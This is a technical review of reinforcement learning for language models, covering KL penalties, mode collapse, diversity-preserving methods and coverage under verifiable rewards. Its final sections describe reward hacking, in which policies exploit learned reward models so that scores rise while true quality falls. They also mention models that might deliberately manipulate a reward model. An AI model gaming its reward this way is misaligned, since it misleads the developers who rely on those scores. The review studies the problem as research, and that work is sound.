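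In theory, even a tiny penalty keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. As β approaches zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up (the 60/30/10 split in the example). The penalty doesn't have to be tiny, either. A β of about 0.23 is small enough to raise a policy from 10% correct answers to 90%.

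In practice, training often ends somewhere else. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with an idealized policy that has a separate adjustable parameter for each outcome. If p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the average), then under training on expected reward alone

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

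Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so common outcomes grow faster than rare ones that earn the same reward. Suppose a policy starts out giving one wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answers A, B and C 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. A binary check rewards all three correct answers equally, so each has an advantage of 0.5. But A's term in the formula is 0.15 and B's is 0.075, so A's share of the correct answers grows. Under this formula, the correct answers split about 80/16/4 among A, B and C when accuracy reaches 96%, and 90/8/2 when it reaches 99%.

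Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective, even with equal rewards. Their formula supports a slightly weaker claim. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the drift continues only while the policy still produces some wrong answers, because the advantages shrink as accuracy rises and would be zero if every outcome earned the same reward. A real language model also shares its parameters among all its outputs, so the formula describes a tendency rather than an exact path.

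Simpler algorithms can keep narrowing a policy's outputs even after it stops making mistakes on its training problems. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs of endpoints, but it kept producing fewer distinct paths until it had only one for each pair. As the variety disappeared, further training also lowered accuracy on new pairs.

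The algorithm used in the experiment didn't subtract the average reward, so it reinforced every correct path it sampled, and chance differences built up. GRPO would have given zero advantage to a group in which every path was correct. In the same experiment, a KL penalty preserved the variety but limited training accuracy, and a stronger penalty limited it further.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a language model with 3 billion parameters. They asked it for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a reward of 1. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one number in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which the reference policy already favoured. Under the formula for π*, the probabilities of the two numbers should have kept the same ratio as in the reference policy, so drift during training probably caused part of the collapse.

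A policy may also be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third, and the easiest way for it to produce a valid sequence is to repeat the same token.

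At β = 0.2, the best policy found in training put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six valid sequences that the policy rarely produced. Dymetman also fitted the same kind of policy directly to the filtered model. That policy was much more varied, but only 39% of its sequences were valid, so a model this limited lost most of its accuracy when it gained variety.

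Most language models are far more flexible than this, but flexibility doesn't always prevent collapse. Dymetman found that even a policy that could exactly represent the filtered model still collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy.

### The dispute over reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the *reverse KL*. It averages over the policy's outputs, so it rises only slightly when the policy drops an output that the reference policy sometimes produces. The *forward KL*, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's outputs. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%. If the trained policy drops C and rescales A and B to 67% and 33%, the reverse KL is only 0.105, but the forward KL is infinite. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering.

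Two papers attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) argues that reverse KL pushes the policy towards a single solution, but that without a penalty, nothing stops the policy from forgetting what it knew. In its experiments, models trained either way could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that GRPO implicitly minimizes a reverse KL to a target that favours high rewards, whatever penalty the developer adds.

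GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the textbook contrast applies when the model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks by minimizing either divergence. If the trained policy is narrow, the more likely cause is that π* was already narrow.

They also derive the best policy under a forward KL penalty, which is β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three answers scored by the learned reward, this gives 25/73/2 at β = 0.05 and 6/94/0.5 at β = 0.01. The outputs still narrow, but considerably more slowly than under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, A keeps 6%, compared with less than 0.1% under reverse KL. With a binary check, forward KL also leaves the answers at 60/30/10.

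The argument in *Beyond Mode Collapse* partly supports this view. The paper describes GRPO as the limiting case in which the target shrinks to the one output with the highest reward. A policy that matched this target would be just as narrow under forward KL. But if several outputs tie for the highest reward, the target spreads evenly over them, so the target alone would not cause a collapse onto one.

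The direction of the divergence can still matter. Dymetman's three-token policy was too limited to match its target, and fitting it with forward KL kept variety that the usual objective destroyed. The 2026 conference version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, states their position more carefully, saying that the penalty shapes both the target and the divergence that training minimizes. The best-supported view is that reverse KL can make a collapse worse, but replacing it doesn't fix a narrow target.

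*SAGE* (2026) reviews several methods that replace or remove the penalty and reports that they can raise pass@k but often make training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt.

### Raising the reward for rare good answers

If the target is the problem, a developer can change it by changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good output. In each batch, MARA takes the good output with the highest reference probability as its anchor, z, and gives every good output y the reward

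R(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards. The added term cancels the differences between the reference policy's probabilities for the good outputs, so π* gives them all the same probability.

In the example with the binary check, A is the anchor. A is twice as likely as B and six times as likely as C, so B's reward rises by β ln 2 and C's by β ln 6. At β = 0.05, the rewards for A, B and C become 1, 1.035 and 1.090, and the best policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

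With the learned reward, the result depends on the threshold. If it is 0.9, each of the three answers again gets a third, and B's higher score no longer counts. If it is 1.0, C falls below it, and the shares become about 49/49/1. MARA therefore discards any information in the reward model's scores about differences among good outputs. It would also give a full share to a bad output that the reward model wrongly scored above the threshold.

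MARA matched ordinary training on correctness in the task of producing 1 or 2, and many of its runs produced the two numbers almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on a learned reward, adding MARA to a version of RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. They set the threshold from the upper range of scores in each batch.

| Training | Reward used in training | Reward from a second model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
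|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Compared with RLOO, MARA scored about 1% lower on the training reward but higher on a reward model not used in training. The gains in diversity are less certain. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version clearly produced more distinct answers than RLOO, and neither version recovered the semantic diversity of the starting model. In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the molecules were no more varied in their broad structure.

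Sinha and colleagues instead correct for frequency with inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. This cancels the multiplier that caused the drift. In the GRPO version, the probability is the outcome's share of the group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, and five are A, two are B and one is C. Ordinary GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Scaling changes their rewards to 1.6, 4 and 8, so A gets an advantage of −0.65, B gets +0.47 and C gets +2.33. The update then moves probability from A to the rarer answers.

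This process has an equilibrium at which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. At that equilibrium, A, B and C would each have a probability of one third under the binary check, and probabilities of 33%, 37% and 30% under the learned reward.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on grids with several equally good regions, where they knew the ideal distribution. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the scaled version found all four and cut the distance from the ideal distribution by 89%. On the four-dimensional grid, it cut the distance by only 29%. Both versions included an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that developers often use to prevent collapse, but ordinary GRPO still collapsed. Sinha and colleagues also report that the scaled version performed as well as or better than the baselines across reasoning and molecule-design tasks.

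The resting point could still reduce accuracy under a learned reward. If a poor fourth answer scored 0.5, it would keep 14% of the probability, whereas the usual objective with a small β would give it almost none. Scores from a preference-trained reward model also have no natural zero, and adding 10 to all of them would make the resting point almost uniform across good and bad answers.

The method also needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same. In a group of eight essays, every text is different, so each has a share of one-eighth and the scaling changes nothing. If the outcome is the final answer to a maths problem, the method treats different ways of reaching that answer as the same.

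### Rehearsing old answers and matching a new target

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, uses forward KL to keep training the policy on what it could already do. Before training, the reference policy answers each prompt several times, and DPH-RL separates the prompts that this policy almost always gets right from the rest. On those prompts, the policy being trained learns to keep giving high probability to the reference policy's answers. On the harder prompts, it trains on the reward with no divergence penalty, which leaves it free to explore. A second version replaces forward KL with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

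In a test on SQL, a language for querying databases, the policy trained with reverse KL wrote its solutions in a single style, while the forward KL policy used several. Li, Zhou and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, since DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and SQL. DPH-RL needs extra sampling before training but no copy of the reference model during training.

These results don't show that changing the direction of the divergence is enough by itself, because DPH-RL also separates easy prompts from hard ones and removes the penalty from the hard ones. This leaves nothing to protect variety on the hard prompts, where the policy can settle on the first method that works.

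DMPO, the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled outputs, it builds a target distribution in which an output's share is proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α controls how even the shares are. The loss penalizes the squared differences between these shares and the policy's relative probabilities for the same outputs, averaged per token so that long outputs aren't at a disadvantage.

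Li, Li and colleagues present DMPO as an approximation to forward KL, but the squared difference it uses is the same in both directions. The new target may matter more. If all the correct outputs in a group earn a reward of 1, they get equal shares of the target, however rare they were under the reference policy. This is close to what MARA does, and it fits GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation at least as well.

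DMPO was tested on hard optimization problems, such as planning a short route through many cities, where valid solutions are plentiful but good ones are rare. Its solutions averaged 43.9% on a measure of closeness to the best known solutions, against 40.1% for GRPO. On a version of the problems with images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. Accuracy in mathematics also rose by 2.0%. These results measure quality, so they are only indirect evidence that the policy explored more widely.

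DMPO could reduce accuracy if the developer gave the second loss too much weight, because the target leaves some probability on wrong outputs. With α = 1, the target for a group of four right and four wrong answers would put 27% of the probability on the wrong ones.

### Giving the policy several roles

The remedies so far try to broaden a single distribution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead uses MODA, which trains a model to answer the same prompt in several numbered roles. The model is told only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, and it develops its own differences between the roles. Each role can have a narrow distribution while the set of answers remains varied. Without a role number, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

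The reward has a quality part and a diversity part. A learned reward model scores each answer and compares it with five answers from the original model to the same prompt. An answer can earn the diversity reward only if it clears a threshold based on those five. The diversity reward is the answer's distance in meaning from the most similar answer by another role. Further penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, which can make an answer different without making it better.

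When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model trained with MODA gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Across four sets of tasks in creative writing and scientific ideas, the average distance in meaning between answers rose from 0.164 to 0.419, but MODA trains on a similar measure. A separate measure, based on whether one answer implies another, rose only from 0.427 to 0.482.

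Accuracy on seven general benchmarks, tested without role numbers, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Most of the gain came from tests of common sense and truthfulness, while accuracy in mathematics rose by about two points. When the model reasoned at length before answering, average accuracy rose by only one point, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. On one creative benchmark, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

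The quality threshold is essential because training on the diversity reward alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Even with the threshold, some of the variety is shallow. When asked for one well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MODA's six roles named six different books, but three of the titles began with "The Night".

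## Do learned rewards give more or less varied outputs than fixed metrics?

Neither kind of reward reliably preserves variety. Policies trained on answer checks become more accurate, but given many attempts they often solve a smaller range of problems than before. Policies trained on human preferences write more similar texts than before. Nearly all of this evidence compares a policy before and after this training, and very few experiments change only the reward.

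### Higher accuracy, lower coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by GRPO and rewarded only for a correct final answer. They used the same prompts and sampling temperature for both.

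The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Base models overtook even some trained models that had started nearly 30% ahead. They also overtook the trained models in code and visual reasoning.

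Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has almost lost the second problem.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were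 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every unit test.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more often find solutions it could already produce, but adds no fundamentally new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

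### The dispute over new solutions

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reviews the debate and reports that Liu and colleagues disagree with the sceptics. They hold that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. The review sides with the sceptics and argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k.

Average pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, so some studies also track individual problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found both gains and losses, with losses offsetting more of the gains as training continued.

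The overtraining paper blames the losses on continued practice with problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

Pass@256 rises about 198 times as fast as p when p is 0.1%, but less than a trillionth as fast when p is one in eight. Further training on a problem that the model already solves once in eight tries can therefore raise pass@1 but adds practically nothing to pass@256. Each update can also disturb the model's rare successes on other problems. When the researchers restricted the updates to problems that the model had failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

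A model's training before reinforcement learning may also affect the diversity of its outputs. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@k when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. The paper suggests that a model that hasn't been trained on the solutions has more left to discover. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss in pass@k, which sometimes appeared only after hundreds of attempts in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

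Both sides depend on a practical definition of "unsolvable". A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. If the trained model then solves that problem regularly, researchers can disagree about whether the ability is new or was already present but rare. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that without outside help RLVR mostly redistributes probability among solutions the model could already sample. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view with the finding that training changed the distribution of final outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

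By late 2026, the claim that RLVR never extends what a model can solve in practice looks too strong, but the weaker claim that ordinary recipes trade coverage for reliability has held up well. None of these experiments shows that a learned reward would have avoided this tradeoff, since the drift towards already common answers occurs with any reward.

Coverage counts only correct answers, but wrong answers also become less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the trained model gave fewer different final answers than the base model to questions they had not yet solved. The answer check had scored all of those attempts zero, so it gave no reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. The paper's explanation is that when a model learns to give less varied answers to questions it can solve, its answers to other questions become less varied too. Hard problems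 then become even harder to solve, because a model that repeats one wrong answer is less likely to find the right one.

### Diversity after preference training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared how models at successive stages of RLHF summarised Reddit posts and followed instructions in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, the standard early study of frozen learned rewards. All the main models came from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. One was trained only to imitate example outputs (supervised fine-tuning), and another was trained this way and then with PPO against a preference-trained reward model.

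The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. They measured diversity by counting distinct word sequences, comparing vectors representing the meaning of the outputs, and using a language model to check how often sentences from different outputs implied or contradicted each other. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a given input. On some measures, outputs for different inputs also became more alike, which suggests that the policy had learned to use a similar style across inputs. However, the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs.

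Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF gives less varied outputs than imitation. They didn't train a policy on a fixed metric, such as ROUGE or an answer check, so their study doesn't show whether RLHF also gives less varied outputs than training on one would.

Imitation, in the form of supervised fine-tuning, can also reduce diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the semantic diversity of poems written by successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but in theory it has the same optimal policy as RLHF with a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed more than half of the original diversity before any preference training, and DPO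 then removed about half of what remained.

Imitation training doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs were more varied than the texts they were meant to imitate, and that supervised fine-tuning could bring models closer to the texts' level of variety whether they started above or below it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that supervised and reward-based training affect diversity differently depending on whether it is measured in next-token predictions or whole outputs. It isn't possible to determine which training stage made a chatbot repetitive by studying only the finished model.

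### How a taste for familiar text reaches the policy

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting pattern in preference data *typicality bias* and argue that it would narrow a policy's outputs even if the reward model predicted the raters' choices perfectly.

Their argument starts with two equally good answers, of which raters more often choose the more conventional one. A reward model trained on those choices learns to give conventional text a bonus. Zhang and colleagues measure how conventional a text is by its log-probability under the base model, which they also use as the reference policy. Leaving out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward becomes

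R(x, y) = R_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x),

where α is the strength of the bias. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies π_ref by exp(R/β). The bonus contributes a factor of exp(α log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. So

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(R_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The reference policy now has more weight, because its probabilities are raised to the power γ. Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is four times β, the first answer gets 97%. An accurate binary check gives no bonus to answers that are likely under the reference policy, so in theory it would leave the probabilities at 60%, 30% and 10%.

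Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that the base model gave a higher probability more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. Across four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. One of those datasets used GPT-4's judgements, so language-model judges may have the same bias.

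More annotation wouldn't remove raters' bias toward conventional answers, since it would only measure their taste more precisely. But when two answers are equally correct, the conventional one may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, but the estimates of α come from the average per token. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the exponent γ would be about 1.1, which narrows the outputs about as much as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.9. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would instead give 12.4. With β at 0.001, the converted weight would give a γ of 6.7, and the narrowing would be severe. Typicality bias is therefore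 a plausible cause of sameness in preference-trained models, but the estimates don't establish how much of the measured loss of diversity it explains.

### Variety that a different prompt can recover

Some of the variety lost from the outputs remains in the model. Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, asks the model for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. They reason that if a model has collapsed onto the most typical joke, asking it for a distribution of jokes will produce the most typical distribution, which is itself varied.

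In one test, a model had to write stories beginning "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, it wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanished and left a cold side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song. Verbalized Sampling also kept the diversity of the Tülu model's poems at around 30% after DPO, nearly three times the diversity with direct prompts.

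Asking for probabilities may not be essential to Verbalized Sampling. Human raters scored the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4. Direct prompts averaged 1.83, a plain request for a list of jokes 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. The gap was wider for poems, where Verbalized Sampling averaged 2.39 and the plain list 2.07. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling.

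These results make it harder to compare rewards. If training mainly changes which answer comes first, sampling one answer at a time will show a larger loss of diversity than asking for lists.

### Experiments that compare rewards

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO, using both kinds of reward in the same training run. Programs such as code sandboxes scored some reasoning tasks. A generative reward model scored the other tasks by comparing the policy's response with a reference, which was a known correct answer for tasks such as mathematics and the best of several earlier outputs for tasks such as creative writing.

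The entropy of the responses fell throughout training. It was notably higher for writing and role-play, where the reward model scored responses without a correct answer for comparison, than for mathematics, coding and logic. The type of reward depended on the type of task, so this difference is not strong evidence that learned rewards preserve variety. A request for a story allows more varied responses than an equation does, whatever the reward.

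The researchers collected five million new prompts, and about 90% of them earned scores suggesting that the policy had beaten the reference response. When they read the high-scoring outputs, they found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited the reward model. They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and started training with code and mathematics. Compared with ordinary training, entropy was higher on the writing tasks and lower on the reasoning tasks, although the rewards were the same. Overall test scores rose by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

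Shen and colleagues attribute this to how finely each reward distinguishes between responses. They grouped prompts by how much the policy's responses differed in their text. When the reward model had no correct answer to compare against, it gave clearly different scores only to responses that differed a lot. The programs gave different scores even to near-identical responses, such as two solutions that differ in one crucial step. A policy trained on coarse distinctions can quickly settle on whichever broad type of response scores highest, losing variety before it learns anything subtler. The evidence is a correlation, and the researchers describe text difference as a rough measure.

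Cleaner comparisons exist, but they are small or measure little about the outputs. Yan and colleagues changed only the metric in their translation experiments. BLEURT led to universal translations, but COMET and UniTE, which are also learned, didn't. Chang and colleagues trained one policy on BLEU and another on a reward model, and both picked up a stock opening phrase. That is only one habit of wording, though, and the policies may have differed more in content.

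Outputs also collapsed under learned rewards in protein design, again with no fixed metric for comparison. In *ProteinZero*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to propose amino-acid sequences that fold into a given shape. Their reward combined the shape predicted by a neural network with an estimate of stability. Without extra measures, the model converged on a narrow set of sequences. Adding diversity to the reward often made training unstable, so they used a separate diversity term in the loss.

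Learned rewards do not always reduce variety, as COMET and UniTE show, and answer checks can reduce it too. Ordinary preference training has repeatedly reduced variety, so there is even less support for saying that learned rewards generally increase it. A learned reward can favour variety when its developers build that in. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that favours rare but good responses when choosing the training data and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

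### Wording, method and final answer

A reward can reduce one kind of variety without affecting another. An answer check ignores wording and method, so a policy can score well without changing either. Both can still become less varied through drift, as when the SQL policy trained with reverse KL settled on one style of solution. Pass@k wouldn't detect that loss. For frozen reward models, researchers have mostly measured differences in wording and meaning, so the effect on the variety of methods is largely unknown.

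Wording is the easiest of the three to isolate. Some recent methods use no verifier and reward the policy for reasoning that makes a reference answer likely. In RLPR, for example, the reward is the average probability the policy gives the reference answer's tokens after its own reasoning. A correct paraphrase gets no reward of its own, so the policy tends to overfit to the reference's wording.

*DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes this reward to allow for paraphrases. It also calculates the average token probability of the answer the policy wrote. If that is lower than the reference answer's, the policy gets a bonus that grows with the gap, but it gets no bonus if the gap exceeds a limit. For example, if the reference answer scores 0.80 and the limit is 0.10, an answer that scores 0.74 gets a bonus for its gap of 0.06, while one that scores 0.30 gets none. The limit rises with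 the reference answer's score, so the policy has more freedom on questions it appears able to answer.

Huang and colleagues measured variety of wording alone by having a language model rewrite the reference answers without changing their meaning, and they manually checked 2,000 of the rewrites. DARL gave the rewrites higher probability than RLPR did, and its entropy stayed higher during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3% accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks and RLPR averaged 50.0%, although DARL did slightly worse on MATH-500.

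This is one of the few experiments in which the reward changed while the model and training data stayed the same. But both rewards come from the policy's own probabilities, so they are neither frozen nor fixed metrics. On the same benchmarks, a policy trained with a rule averaged 48.8% and one trained with a learned verifier averaged 48.3%, but that comparison covers only accuracy.

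## How do policies exploit learned rewards?

A reward model scores outputs most accurately when they resemble its training data. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's outputs, so they soon resemble that data less and the reward model makes more errors. Training reinforces high-scoring outputs, including those scored too high, so the policy drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates. The hotel reviews that BLEURT scored highly as translations of any text are an extreme example.

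Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the mildest case, the proxy reward equals the true reward plus random noise, and choosing the highest score means choosing partly for lucky noise. If both parts follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, an output with proxy score s has an expected true reward of

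s · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

When the two variances are equal, an output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The policy still improves, but by less than its score increases.

The problem is worse when a pattern in the training data does not hold outside it. If longer answers were better throughout the data, the reward model may score every longer answer higher, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. The true reward can then fall while the proxy reward rises, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*.

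### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and used most of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score throughout.

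The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors erode that gain. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which it falls back to zero. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), about 37% of the distance at which it falls back to zero.

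Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − (n−1)/n, and d is the square root of that divergence, so the gain peaks when choosing among roughly 150 candidates and reaches zero at roughly 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, because it can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

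Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their errors lowered the gold score less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than the one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

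The gold model is also a learned reward model, built much like the proxies. The curves don't show errors that the gold model shares with the proxies, so the gap between a proxy and human judgement could be larger than it appears.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

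σ √( 2 · min(K, log M) ),

where σ is the spread of true quality among the outputs. (The full formula also includes a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.)

The formula comes from treating optimisation as selection. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m). A KL limit of K lets the policy select among about e^K draws, while M comparisons provide information about at most 2M outputs. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain.

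Gao and colleagues' curves show that a given reward model has a best KL distance, and the new law implies that developers should raise the KL limit, K, with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only about 0.7. Extra data also brings quickly diminishing returns. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper bound on the gain by 40%.

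The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The √(log M) curve fit clearly better than the log M curve only for the larger proxies.

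The law predicts how high the true reward peaks but not how steeply it falls afterward. Aouad and colleagues tested the law only by selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed policy, so nobody knows how well it describes reinforcement learning.

### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a more accurate reward model is safer to optimise against, but Huang and colleagues found a case in mathematics where the more accurate model was less safe.

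In a first test, three common rule-based checkers graded a fixed set of answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules missed about 14% of the correct answers, and 22% on a harder dataset. They missed a larger share when a more capable model wrote the answers, since harder problems tend to have answers with many written forms.

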